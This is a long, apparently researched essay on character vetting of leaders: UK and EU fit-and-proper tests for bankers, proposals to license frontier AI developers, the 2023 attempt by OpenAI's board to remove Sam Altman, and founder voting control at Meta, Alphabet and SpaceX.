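Before someone can run a large bank in Britain or the euro area, a regulator must decide whether they are "fit and proper", based on their integrity, competence and finances. Unlike the screening of nuclear workers, this test covers chief executives and chairs, and anyone who wants to own a large part of a bank faces a similar one. People who fail can challenge the decision in a court or tribunal, which gives them more protection than people who are refused a security clearance.

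### The British and European tests

Britain introduced its senior managers regime in March 2016, after a financial crisis in which regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for their banks' failures. A bank needs approval before it appoints a chief executive, chair, finance director or certain other senior managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, shares this work with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks behave.

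The bank has to check the candidate first. It asks past employers for references covering the previous six years, looks for criminal convictions and sends the regulators a statement of what the candidate will be responsible for. The regulators can then interview the candidate.

The Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), a ruling on a former chief executive of Barclays, sets out the regulator's criteria for judging senior executives. The most important are honesty, integrity and reputation, then competence, then financial soundness. Integrity has no strict legal definition. People can lack it without being dishonest, for example by ignoring obvious warning signs or taking an unreasonable risk that a statement will mislead someone. They can also lack it by having no "ethical compass".

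That last phrase might describe a psychopath, but a regulator can apply it without a psychologist because the judgement depends on what the person did and knew at the time. The FCA also treats serious bullying and harassment as relevant to fitness, which brings the assessment a little closer to a test for cruelty.

Approved managers must act with integrity and be open with regulators. They must also volunteer anything a regulator would reasonably expect to hear about. The FCA can fine those who break these rules. If it decides that someone is not fit and proper, it can ban them from some or all jobs in regulated financial firms, to protect the public rather than to punish them.

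The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, assesses directors' experience, reputation, independence, available time and contribution to the board as a whole. According to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments*, banks are mainly responsible for checking candidates, while the ECB acts as a "gatekeeper". Candidates fill in a detailed questionnaire and provide evidence such as criminal records. The ECB normally interviews a new chief executive or chair of a major banking group, and it can hold a second interview if doubts remain.

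The assessment continues after appointment. Banks must immediately report new facts that could affect a director's suitability, according to the ECB's notice *Fit and proper* (2026). The ECB can remove a director who no longer meets the standard.

### Jes Staley and the letter from Barclays

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. He had met Jeffrey Epstein in 1999 or 2000, when he ran JP Morgan's private bank and Epstein was a client. In 2008 a Florida court convicted Epstein of procuring a minor for prostitution. Federal authorities arrested him in July 2019 on charges that included sex trafficking of minors, and he died in prison that August.

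The FCA then asked Barclays how it had satisfied itself that there was nothing improper in Staley's relationship with Epstein. Barclays replied in October with a letter that Staley had reviewed and approved. The bank wrote that he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was well before he joined Barclays. The FCA relied on this and decided it did not need to enquire further.

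A month later, JP Morgan told the FCA that it had found relevant documents, and the FCA used its legal powers to obtain emails between Staley and Epstein. The FCA's *Decision Notice* (2023) counts more than 1,100 emails between July 2008 and December 2012, and almost 600 more by October 2015. Staley had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and had visited Epstein's private island in April 2015. That October he told Epstein that a Barclays committee had approved his appointment, which was still confidential, and they emailed until three days before the bank announced it.

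The FCA accused Staley of letting Barclays mislead the regulator. It made no finding that he saw or knew of any of Epstein's alleged crimes. Staley denied the accusation, arguing that the letter was meant only to assure the FCA that neither he nor Barclays had known about or been involved in Epstein's unlawful conduct, not to define his friendship with Epstein.

The Upper Tribunal rejected Staley's argument in June 2025. It found that he knew both statements were inaccurate and had a clear motive for playing down the relationship, since a full account might have led to an investigation and put his career at risk. His conduct was reckless, which counts as a lack of integrity but is not the same as dishonesty. The tribunal also accepted that there was no evidence that he had lacked integrity at any other time in his career, and that he seemed to have performed very well at Barclays.

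The tribunal reduced his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had by then cancelled shares he might have received. It left the decision on the ban to the FCA, whose *Final Notice* (2025) prohibits him from holding a senior management role at any regulated financial firm.

The FCA had two specific statements, emails that contradicted them and a rule requiring senior managers to be frank, so it could win this case without judging Staley's character. But it had believed the statements until another bank came forward. At least one newspaper had asked Barclays about the friendship before Staley's appointment, and the FCA thinks Barclays based its misleading replies on what Staley had told it. A regulator that relies on a company's account of its chief executive may learn only what the chief executive has told the company.

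The process was also slow. The ban came almost six years after the letter. Staley had already left Barclays in October 2021, two days after the FCA told him its preliminary conclusions.

Staley had kept his job after an earlier case. In 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter raising concerns about its hiring, and he repeatedly tried to find out who had written it. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They could have imposed sanctions that removed him, as Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Regulators Fine Barclays’ CEO for Errors of Judgement* (2018) notes, but they did not find that he lacked integrity. An integrity test does not rank misconduct by the harm it could do. At an AI company, trying to identify an anonymous critic might do more harm than giving a misleading description of a friendship, because it could stop staff from reporting dangers.

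The tribunal does not always support the FCA, so it offers a protection that Robert Oppenheimer lacked when he lost his security clearance in 1954. In another case in 2023, it held that the FCA had failed to prove that three people it wanted to ban lacked integrity. According to A&O Shearman (2023), it then made a rare order for costs against the FCA, partly because it thought the regulator had not done enough to investigate reasonably.

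### Silvio Berlusconi's shares in a bank

A ban on managing a bank would achieve little if the banned person could buy the bank and choose its directors. EU law therefore requires buyers to get separate approval for a "qualifying holding", which is at least 10% of a bank's capital or votes, or a smaller stake that gives significant influence over management. Owners need approval again before they reach 20%, 30% or 50%. Because the rule counts votes as well as capital, it would cover a founder who had sold most of their shares but kept special voting rights.

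The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Fininvest v ECB and Others* (2024) lists the criteria for assessing a prospective buyer of a stake in a bank. They include the buyer's reputation and finances, and the reputation and experience of anyone who would run the bank after the purchase. In the euro area, a national regulator examines the buyer and proposes a decision, and the European Central Bank (ECB) makes it. The ECB can refuse only if it has reasonable grounds under the criteria or the buyer has supplied incomplete information.

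Silvio Berlusconi, the media owner and former Italian prime minister, owned 61% of the holding company Fininvest, which owned 30.1% of the financial group Mediolanum. His conviction for tax fraud became final in August 2013. In October 2014 the Bank of Italy decided that he no longer met the reputation requirement. It ordered Fininvest to sell its shares in Mediolanum above 9.99% within 30 months and suspended the voting rights on those shares in the meantime.

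An order to sell is a much stronger remedy than any available to an ordinary board, since nobody at Mediolanum had to outvote Berlusconi. But the sale never happened. Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, suspended the order in December 2015 and annulled it the following March. According to Courthouse News, the court's reason was that Berlusconi had owned the stake before the law required owners to have a good reputation.

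By then Mediolanum had merged into its subsidiary, Banca Mediolanum, so Fininvest held shares directly in the bank. The Bank of Italy and the ECB treated this as a new acquisition that needed approval. In October 2016 the ECB opposed it because of Berlusconi's reputation and, according to A&O Shearman, serious doubts that he would ensure sound and prudent management.

In *Fininvest and Berlusconi v ECB* (2022), the General Court of the European Union upheld the ECB's decision. The judges worried that a narrow definition of "acquisition" would let owners escape assessment by rearranging how they held their shares. They also ruled that a buyer's reputation does not depend on how much influence the buyer is likely to have.

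The EU's highest court overturned that judgment on September 19, 2024, more than a year after Berlusconi's death. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Prudential supervision of credit institutions* (2024), explains that he had only kept a stake he acquired well before the relevant EU rules became part of Italian law. The court ruled that the ECB could not apply those rules to him retroactively, but it did not find that his reputation was good enough.

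The founders and early investors who control AI developers also acquired their shares before any such law existed. A law that tested only new buyers would miss them, so legislators would have to include existing owners explicitly. Ordering an owner to sell shares would probably lead to years of litigation. Suspending the owner's voting rights is easier to reverse and takes effect sooner, so it may be the more useful part of the Italian order to copy.

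### Paul Flowers at the Co-operative Bank

Regulators can also approve someone who turns out to be a bad choice. Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and local councillor, became chair of Britain's Co-operative Bank in 2010, under the rules that preceded the senior managers regime. He had worked in banking only briefly, as a young man. The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, interviewed and approved him but asked the bank to appoint deputy chairs with more financial experience. MPs later heard that Flowers had done well in psychometric tests when the bank was choosing its chair.

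In 2013 the bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. Flowers, who had by then stepped down, told a parliamentary committee that November that the bank had about £3 billion in assets, when it had about £47 billion. Later that month, a newspaper published a video that appeared to show him buying illegal drugs, and in 2014 he pleaded guilty to possession. The FCA banned him from the industry in 2018. It found that while he was chair he had called premium-rate chat lines on his work phone and used his work email to send sexually explicit messages and discuss illegal drugs.

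Many of the Co-operative Bank's bad loans came from a merger in 2009, before Flowers became chair, so a better chair might not have saved the bank. Approving him was still a mistake, because the regulator knew he was inexperienced and relied on his deputies to make up for it. But the conduct that led to his ban took place while he was in the job, so an interview beforehand could not have revealed it.

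### Records, honesty and the power of a licence

Fit-and-proper tests work best when regulators have evidence to check, such as Berlusconi's criminal conviction or the hundreds of emails Staley had written. The duty to be frank is especially useful because a regulator can ask a question and later compare the answer with the evidence. Someone who hides an embarrassing fact may lose their career for hiding it, even if the fact alone would not have ended it.

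A cruel person with a clean record who answered truthfully could still pass. But the most worrying people described in the literature on malevolence are manipulative as well as cruel, and a manipulative person who runs a regulated company for years will have many chances to mislead the regulator. A duty of candour might catch some of them, though a breach would not show whether they were malevolent.

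Bank regulators can act on what they find because a bank cannot legally take deposits without a licence. If the FCA bans a chief executive, the bank would break the law by keeping them, so their removal does not depend on whether the directors have the courage or the votes. Most AI developers have an enforcement gap, meaning nobody has both the authority and the practical power to act on a finding against the person in charge. Someone the FCA had banned from running a bank could still legally run a frontier AI developer.

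### Licensing AI developers

Some proposals would give AI regulators a similar power to withhold permission. In 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for licensing advanced AI models. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) considered how such a system might work at three stages: assembling a large computing cluster, training a model and releasing it. Companies could need a separate licence for each stage or a single licence with continuing obligations.

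Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, would make licences conditional on good security, rigorous testing for dangerous capabilities and monitoring after release. The security conditions could include programmes to detect insider threats, but Smith does not propose a character test for executives or owners. The omission is a little surprising, since he opens by citing OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a sign that the government needs to act. Adding such a test would be fairly simple in principle. To receive or keep a licence, a developer would need approval for its chief executive, its head of security and anyone with a large share of the votes.

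### FINRA and the Hassabis plan

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI in July 2026. It would have the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

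Brokers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and their firms submit their fingerprints, employment history and details of criminal charges and customer complaints. Most must also pass exams. A felony conviction in the previous ten years normally disqualifies someone. FINRA can fine or suspend people or bar them from the industry, and it publishes their disciplinary records online. People it bars can appeal, first within FINRA and then to the Securities and Exchange Commission and a federal court. A brokerage firm also needs FINRA's approval before anyone acquires 25% or more of its equity.

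Hassabis's plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, includes very little vetting of this kind. He describes a body that would test models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. He mentions screening people only once, when he includes "vetting key personnel" in a list of good practices that developers would "be encouraged to adopt". He does not say who counts as key or what the vetting should look for. Since developers would do the vetting themselves, a chief executive would probably be in charge of it and not be vetted.

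Hassabis presents the plan's technical focus as a strength. He is partly right, because officials would find it harder to get rid of a political opponent with a test of hacking ability than with a judgement of character. But the person who controls a model can still use it to do great harm even if it passes every safety test, and might also have access to a version without the public version's safeguards.

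The plan could still provide the legal power that a character test needs. Developers would at first voluntarily share models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, developers could release a model in the United States only if it passed. Congress could then also require developers' leaders to be fit and proper.

However, control over releases would be weaker than a bank licence, because a developer could keep its best model for its own use. Forethought's scenarios for an AI-enabled coup do not depend on a public release. Smith also warns that rules which apply only at release would not stop a rival country from stealing a model during training. A character test for AI leaders would therefore have to be a condition of training large models, or of operating the computing clusters they need.

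The standards body Hassabis proposes would find it harder to be independent than FINRA does. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker pays for much of its work. Only a few companies train frontier models, and Hassabis expects most of the body's money to come from industry. If it judged those companies' leaders, it would be judging the people who run its main funders. Government funding would avoid this but could leave the body more exposed to political pressure.

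An AI regulator would also have less evidence to judge from. Candidates to run a bank have often spent decades in regulated firms and have former employers who can provide references, whereas a founder who started an AI company at 25 may never have had an employer. The regulator could still require truthful answers about matters within its remit, such as whether the company had released a model despite a failed safety test, and check them against internal records.

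The hardest problem may be how slowly regulators act. The FCA took nearly six years to ban Staley, while Hassabis thinks that AI with all of the brain's cognitive abilities is "probably only a few short years away". A useful regulator would need the power to suspend an executive, or an owner's voting rights, during an investigation, with a quick hearing before an independent judge. The AI laws that American states have enacted so far do not make a developer's right to operate depend on who leads it, so the decision to remove the head of an AI company rests mostly with its directors and shareholders.

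## OpenAI's attempt to remove its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because the directors no longer trusted what he told them. Within five days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. This seems to be the only time a frontier AI developer's board has acted on a judgement of its leader's character.

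### A board that investors could not overrule

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, which the nonprofit's board also controlled. Investors in the subsidiary got no vote on who ran it. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the chief executive's dismissal only moments beforehand.

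The board had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. AI Business' *OpenAI Fires CEO Sam Altman* lists the other four as chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University. Those four formed a majority, so they could dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval. He had no block of voting shares that he could use to replace them.

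Around the time he became chief executive, Altman also made an unofficial promise to Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three confirmed this to the New Yorker, although Altman disputed that he had made the promise in exchange for the job, and Brockman called it informal. The board was alarmed when it found out. The condition was not met in 2023 because Brockman sided with Altman.

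### Sutskever's memos and the charge against Altman

The fullest account of the evidence is the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who read the memos that Sutskever sent to the three outside directors. At the directors' request, he and like-minded colleagues had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with explanatory notes. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied some of the material. Sutskever included photographs taken with a phone, apparently so that the company would not notice, and sent the final memos as disappearing messages. One director who received them remembered him as "terrified".

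The memos alleged that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and directors and had deceived them about safety procedures. In 2023, for example, Altman apparently told Murati that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need safety approval, and cited OpenAI's general counsel. When she asked the general counsel, he said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. OpenAI told the New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal".

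The outside directors also had doubts about Altman. In December 2022, he assured them that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. An employee asked McCauley whether she knew about a "breach" in India, where Microsoft had launched an early ChatGPT before finishing a required safety check. Altman had not mentioned this during hours of briefings.

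Farrow and Marantz described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026) but found no single decisive document. Some of the allegations were minor, such as the claim that Altman had offered the same job to two people. A pattern like this can be good evidence, but it is hard to explain quickly to outsiders. The British regulator that banned Jes Staley had a simpler case to explain, because emails contradicted two sentences in a letter.

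Sutskever told another director that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button". The board gave a narrower official reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications". It did not accuse him of cruelty or make any claim about his personality, and a lack of candour is not evidence of malevolence. The complaint was still serious, because part-time directors know mostly what the chief executive tells them and cannot supervise one whose word they doubt.

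### Five days in November

Altman was at a Formula 1 race in Las Vegas when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read out a short statement dismissing him. The board made Murati interim chief executive, but she campaigned for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

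The directors' silence did much to undermine their decision. On legal advice, they gave the public almost no explanation and told OpenAI's partners little more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recalled that he "couldn't get anything out of anybody". Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, asked around for signs of embezzlement or sexual harassment and found none. Altman's advisers offered their own explanation, that effective altruists worried about AI had staged a coup. The directors had some reason to keep quiet, since publishing the memos would probably have exposed the colleagues who had helped with them. But staff and investors had to choose a side without knowing the case against Altman.

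Employees had a financial reason to side with Altman. Before his dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to complete a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions of dollars. Within hours of the dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

OpenAI employees might lose a fortune if they stayed with the board, and Microsoft then made it easier for them to leave. It announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported, and offered jobs to any employees who followed them.

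Most of OpenAI's employees, even Murati, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board brought Altman back. Colleagues called some of those who hesitated and pleaded with them to sign. Altman's allies also lobbied Sutskever, who later testified that he had come to believe OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman did not return. Toner thought the board could only undo the dismissal or let the company fall apart.

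It is hard to know how much of the revolt was due to loyalty and how much to money. Many employees admired Altman, and the board had given them no reason to change their minds. Whatever their motives, the directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but lacked the practical power to keep him out, and no change to the voting rules would have given them that power.

### Altman's account

Altman denies that he set out to deceive anyone. He told the New Yorker that he used to be too eager to avoid conflict, especially early in his career, and that he had changed his commitments in good faith as the field changed. According to people on a call after the dismissal, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and he replied that he could not change his personality. One director took this as an admission that he would keep lying. Altman said he did not remember the exchange and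 might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force.

Several people defended Altman or blamed the board. The investor Ron Conway called the directors "rogue". Sue Yoon, a former director, thought they were too inexperienced for the job and that Altman had got caught up in his own sales pitches rather than being a Machiavellian villain. Others dismissed Sutskever and Dario Amodei as failed rivals for Altman's position. Amodei had kept critical notes about Altman for years before leaving OpenAI and co-founding Anthropic.

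The best argument on Altman's side is that the directors relied on a file he had not seen and dismissed him before he could answer it. A bank executive accused of lacking integrity can see the regulator's case and reply to it before a final decision. Given the same chance, Altman might have explained some of the incidents. The directors presumably feared that a warning would give him time to organise against them, and the fear had some basis, since he did so quickly after his dismissal.

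### The new directors and the outside review

During the negotiations, Altman demanded that the directors who had removed him resign. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman also made concessions, returning without his board seat and accepting an outside review, which the departing directors had insisted on.

The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard. They joined after close conversations with Altman, who had texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor handling the investigation. McCauley later testified that when Taylor was discussed as a possible director earlier, she had worried that he would defer to Altman. In messages to staff about Altman's return, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review, and Taylor and Summers then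 chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Altman had therefore helped to pick the people who oversaw the review of him, which gave critics a good reason to want a detailed public report, although it does not show that the overseers were biased.

In March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary, about 800 words long, of the law firm WilmerHale's investigation into Sam Altman's dismissal. According to the summary, the firm had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's response.

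WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal wasn't warranted, which is a stronger claim, because a board may have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being required to. Taylor told reporters that the review also found that the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024).

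WilmerHale's finding about safety seems to conflict with the memos that accused Altman of deceiving colleagues about safety procedures. The two are compatible if the directors were worried that he was not telling them the truth but did not think any particular product was dangerous. Without a longer report, outsiders cannot check whether WilmerHale meant this.

The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale never wrote a report, and that its lawyers briefed only Taylor and Summers, and did so orally. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. One employee thought the investigators cared only about the events around the dismissal and not about Altman's record of honesty. Some of the lawyers involved called the review independent and careful, and Taylor saw "no need for a formal written report". After the review, the board gave Altman his seat back, elected three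 more directors and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### Testimony in the Musk lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and left in 2018, sued Altman and the company in 2024, arguing that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. He asked the court to award tens of billions of dollars in damages, undo OpenAI's restructuring, and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

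Some of the earlier accusations were repeated under oath at the OpenAI trial. In recorded testimony, Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also testified that he had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety step, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Asked whether he had been honest with her, she answered "not always". Altman took the stand on May 12 to rebut the attacks on his leadership (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

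On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whom to believe. The verdict was only advisory (Fortune, 2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that it left the allegations about Altman's conduct largely unresolved.

One reason for caution about the case is that Musk runs a competing AI company, and OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a rival. Farrow and Marantz also found that intermediaries connected to Musk had circulated dossiers on Altman. The two reporters spent months looking into a damaging rumour that people at rival companies had repeated to them, and found no evidence for it. Any system that vets AI leaders by collecting complaints would attract dossiers and rumours like these.

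The New Yorker investigation deserves more weight because its reporters interviewed more than a hundred people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times. The blogger thezvi, who himself regards Altman as untrustworthy, wrote in *OpenAI #16* that the article was mostly fair but sometimes framed events to look suspicious.

### Who can remove the chief executive now

The failed dismissal started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, objected, and OpenAI settled on a different plan, which took effect in October 2025.

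The business is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning it must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Altman told Congress that he had no equity in OpenAI, but he indicated to the New Yorker that this could soon change.

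The company's directors can therefore still dismiss Altman. If they refused, the Foundation could replace them with people who would. But the two boards have nearly the same members. In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the government's AI standards centre, to its own board only.

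If nobody else has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, and only Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, are not also on the company's board. A majority is six votes, so even if both men wanted to replace the company's directors, they would need the support of at least four people who serve on that board.

No shareholder could vote to remove OpenAI's directors in 2023, but shareholders have since gained some power too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that opposed the original plan, points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove company directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes matched the stakes at closing, investors and employees could reach two-thirds without the Foundation only if about nine in ten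 of their votes agreed. A director who wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive would have to consider that possibility.

The attorneys general obtained conditions that make it less important who the chief executive is. Under the most useful one, the Foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that, under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates otherwise decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee could overrule Altman about one model without trying to dismiss him, and employees and investors would have much less reason to revolt over a delayed product than over a dismissal.

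The conditions also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This would help a board dismiss a chief executive for hiding a failed safety test, but it might not help a board that had simply stopped trusting him. By WilmerHale's account, the 2023 dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety, so directors who made the same decision today might have to weigh shareholders' interests.

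The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires most of the company's directors to be independent of management, and those who also sit on the Foundation's board to receive annual training. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to losing its sole right to appoint directors. The attorneys general could intervene from outside the company by going to court if the Foundation's directors neglected the mission, but neither can directly dismiss a chief executive.

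Critics doubt that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control is "illusory", because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try to impose its judgement about who should run the company, but the result gives later boards little encouragement to do the same. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

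Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another dramatic dismissal. That seems right, because a sudden dismissal would be even more expensive with a public share sale approaching. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that the sale may come as early as 2027.

### Colleagues as witnesses and as a veto

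The evidence against Altman came from people who had worked with him for years, and no questionnaire could have produced it. Murati complained that he told different people different things, which colleagues can discover only by comparing notes. This partly answers the worry that a manipulative candidate would charm his assessors. Even if he charmed each of them separately, comparing their accounts could still reveal contradictions.

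Earlier colleagues would have given a background investigator more mixed accounts of Altman. Senior employees at Loopt, his first company, twice asked its board to replace him, according to a biography by Keach Hagey, though a Loopt director denied that these were serious attempts. Some partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman ran until 2019, complained about him to its co-founder Paul Graham. Altman says Y Combinator never fired him, and Graham has said he only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Many other colleagues were fiercely loyal to Altman. An investigator in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that he was a talented leader whose statements needed checking.

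Colleagues also have their own interests. Murati briefly got Altman's job, and she, Sutskever and Amodei have all since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. That later competition does not explain why Sutskever and Amodei wrote down their concerns while they still worked at OpenAI, but colleagues can also be rivals within a company. These interests are a good reason for a board to have someone independent check colleagues' evidence before acting on it.

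The same colleagues then helped to reverse Altman's removal. Murati had given the board material against him, and she told the New Yorker that everything she shared was accurate, yet she signed the letter demanding his return. She could have believed the accusations and still thought that the collapse of OpenAI would be worse. Most of the other signatories had probably never seen the memos, and they were considering the company's survival and the value of their shares rather than Altman's honesty.

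A future board could prepare better by first hiring outside investigators, suspending the chief executive while they work, hearing his reply and publishing a written summary of the reasons for its decision. It could also arrange beforehand for a planned share sale to go ahead regardless of who is in charge. OpenAI's whistleblower hotline may bring in more evidence, but a lack of evidence was not the main reason the dismissal failed.

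Employees who can walk out also protect a company from a reckless board or a dangerous chief executive, so it would be a mistake to try to remove their veto altogether. The veto works only while the company needs them. If AI systems took over most of the research, a board could dismiss its chief executive without fearing a mass resignation, but a chief executive who controlled those systems could defy the board.

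## Founders who cannot be outvoted at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

OpenAI's directors failed to keep Sam Altman out in 2023 even though he had no votes against them. Directors at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX would be in a weaker position, because each company's founders hold most of the votes that elect its board. All three companies train advanced AI: Alphabet through Google DeepMind, Meta through its own teams, and SpaceX through xAI, the Elon Musk company it acquired in February 2026.

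### How a minority owner gets most of the votes

The founders keep control through dual-class shares. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while the founders hold Class B shares, which carry ten.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns 15 with ten votes each, and investors own the other 85 with one vote each. The founder has 150 of the 235 votes, or 64%, but owns 15% of the company. With these voting rights, a founder who owns more than about 9% of the shares can outvote everyone else combined.

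Class B shares normally turn into Class A shares when a founder sells them, so the buyer doesn't get the extra votes. Alphabet also has Class C shares with no votes, which it can give to employees without weakening its founders' control.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, has more than 61% of its votes, according to a shareholder proposal on a page from PRI, a network of responsible investors (*Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). He owns about 13.3% of the company, according to RankRed's *Who Owns Meta in 2026?*

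Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held 52.7% of Alphabet's votes at its annual meeting in June 2026. They own less than 11% of the company, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Their votes are split roughly equally, so neither has a majority alone. Both are directors, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai. A scheme that screened only chief executives would therefore examine him and not the two founders who can replace him.

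Musk has the most secure position of the four. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the June 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares, puts his share of the votes after the sale at 82.4%. The share counts in the prospectus imply that he would own about 46% of the company. That includes 1.3 billion shares, a tenth of the total, which he can already vote but will keep only if he meets performance and other conditions. He still had more than 82% of the votes in August, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*.

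Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares also elect 51% of the directors on their own, which rounds up to five of the eight. The investors' association CII (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company that this right lasts as long as any Class B share exists. Musk owns 91.6% of the class. If the other Class B holders kept their shares, he could sell until he owned less than 4% of SpaceX and still choose most of its board.

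### Why a founder can replace the board

Suppose investigators prove that a founder running one of these companies hid a failed safety test, and the directors dismiss him as chief executive. American company law generally allows this, but whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually remove the directors. At Alphabet, shareholders can do so with or without cause, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Many companies also let a majority act in writing, without a meeting. A controlling founder could therefore remove the directors, appoint new ones and get his job back within a day.

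In 2019, the independent directors of the American retailer Sears Hometown planned to liquidate part of the business. Eddie Lampert, the controlling shareholder, removed two directors and changed the company's bylaws to block the plan. A Delaware court ruled in 2024 that his actions were lawful because he had reasonable grounds to believe the plan would destroy value. But it ordered compensation for the other shareholders because he had later bought them out at a low price.

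Directors can try to dilute a controller's votes before the controller removes them. Directors of the broadcaster CBS tried this in 2018 against the Redstone family, whose holding company had about 80% of the votes. They approved a special dividend of voting shares that would have reduced the holding company's votes to about 17% of the total. A Delaware judge declined to stop the family from interfering, and CBS dropped the plan in a settlement.

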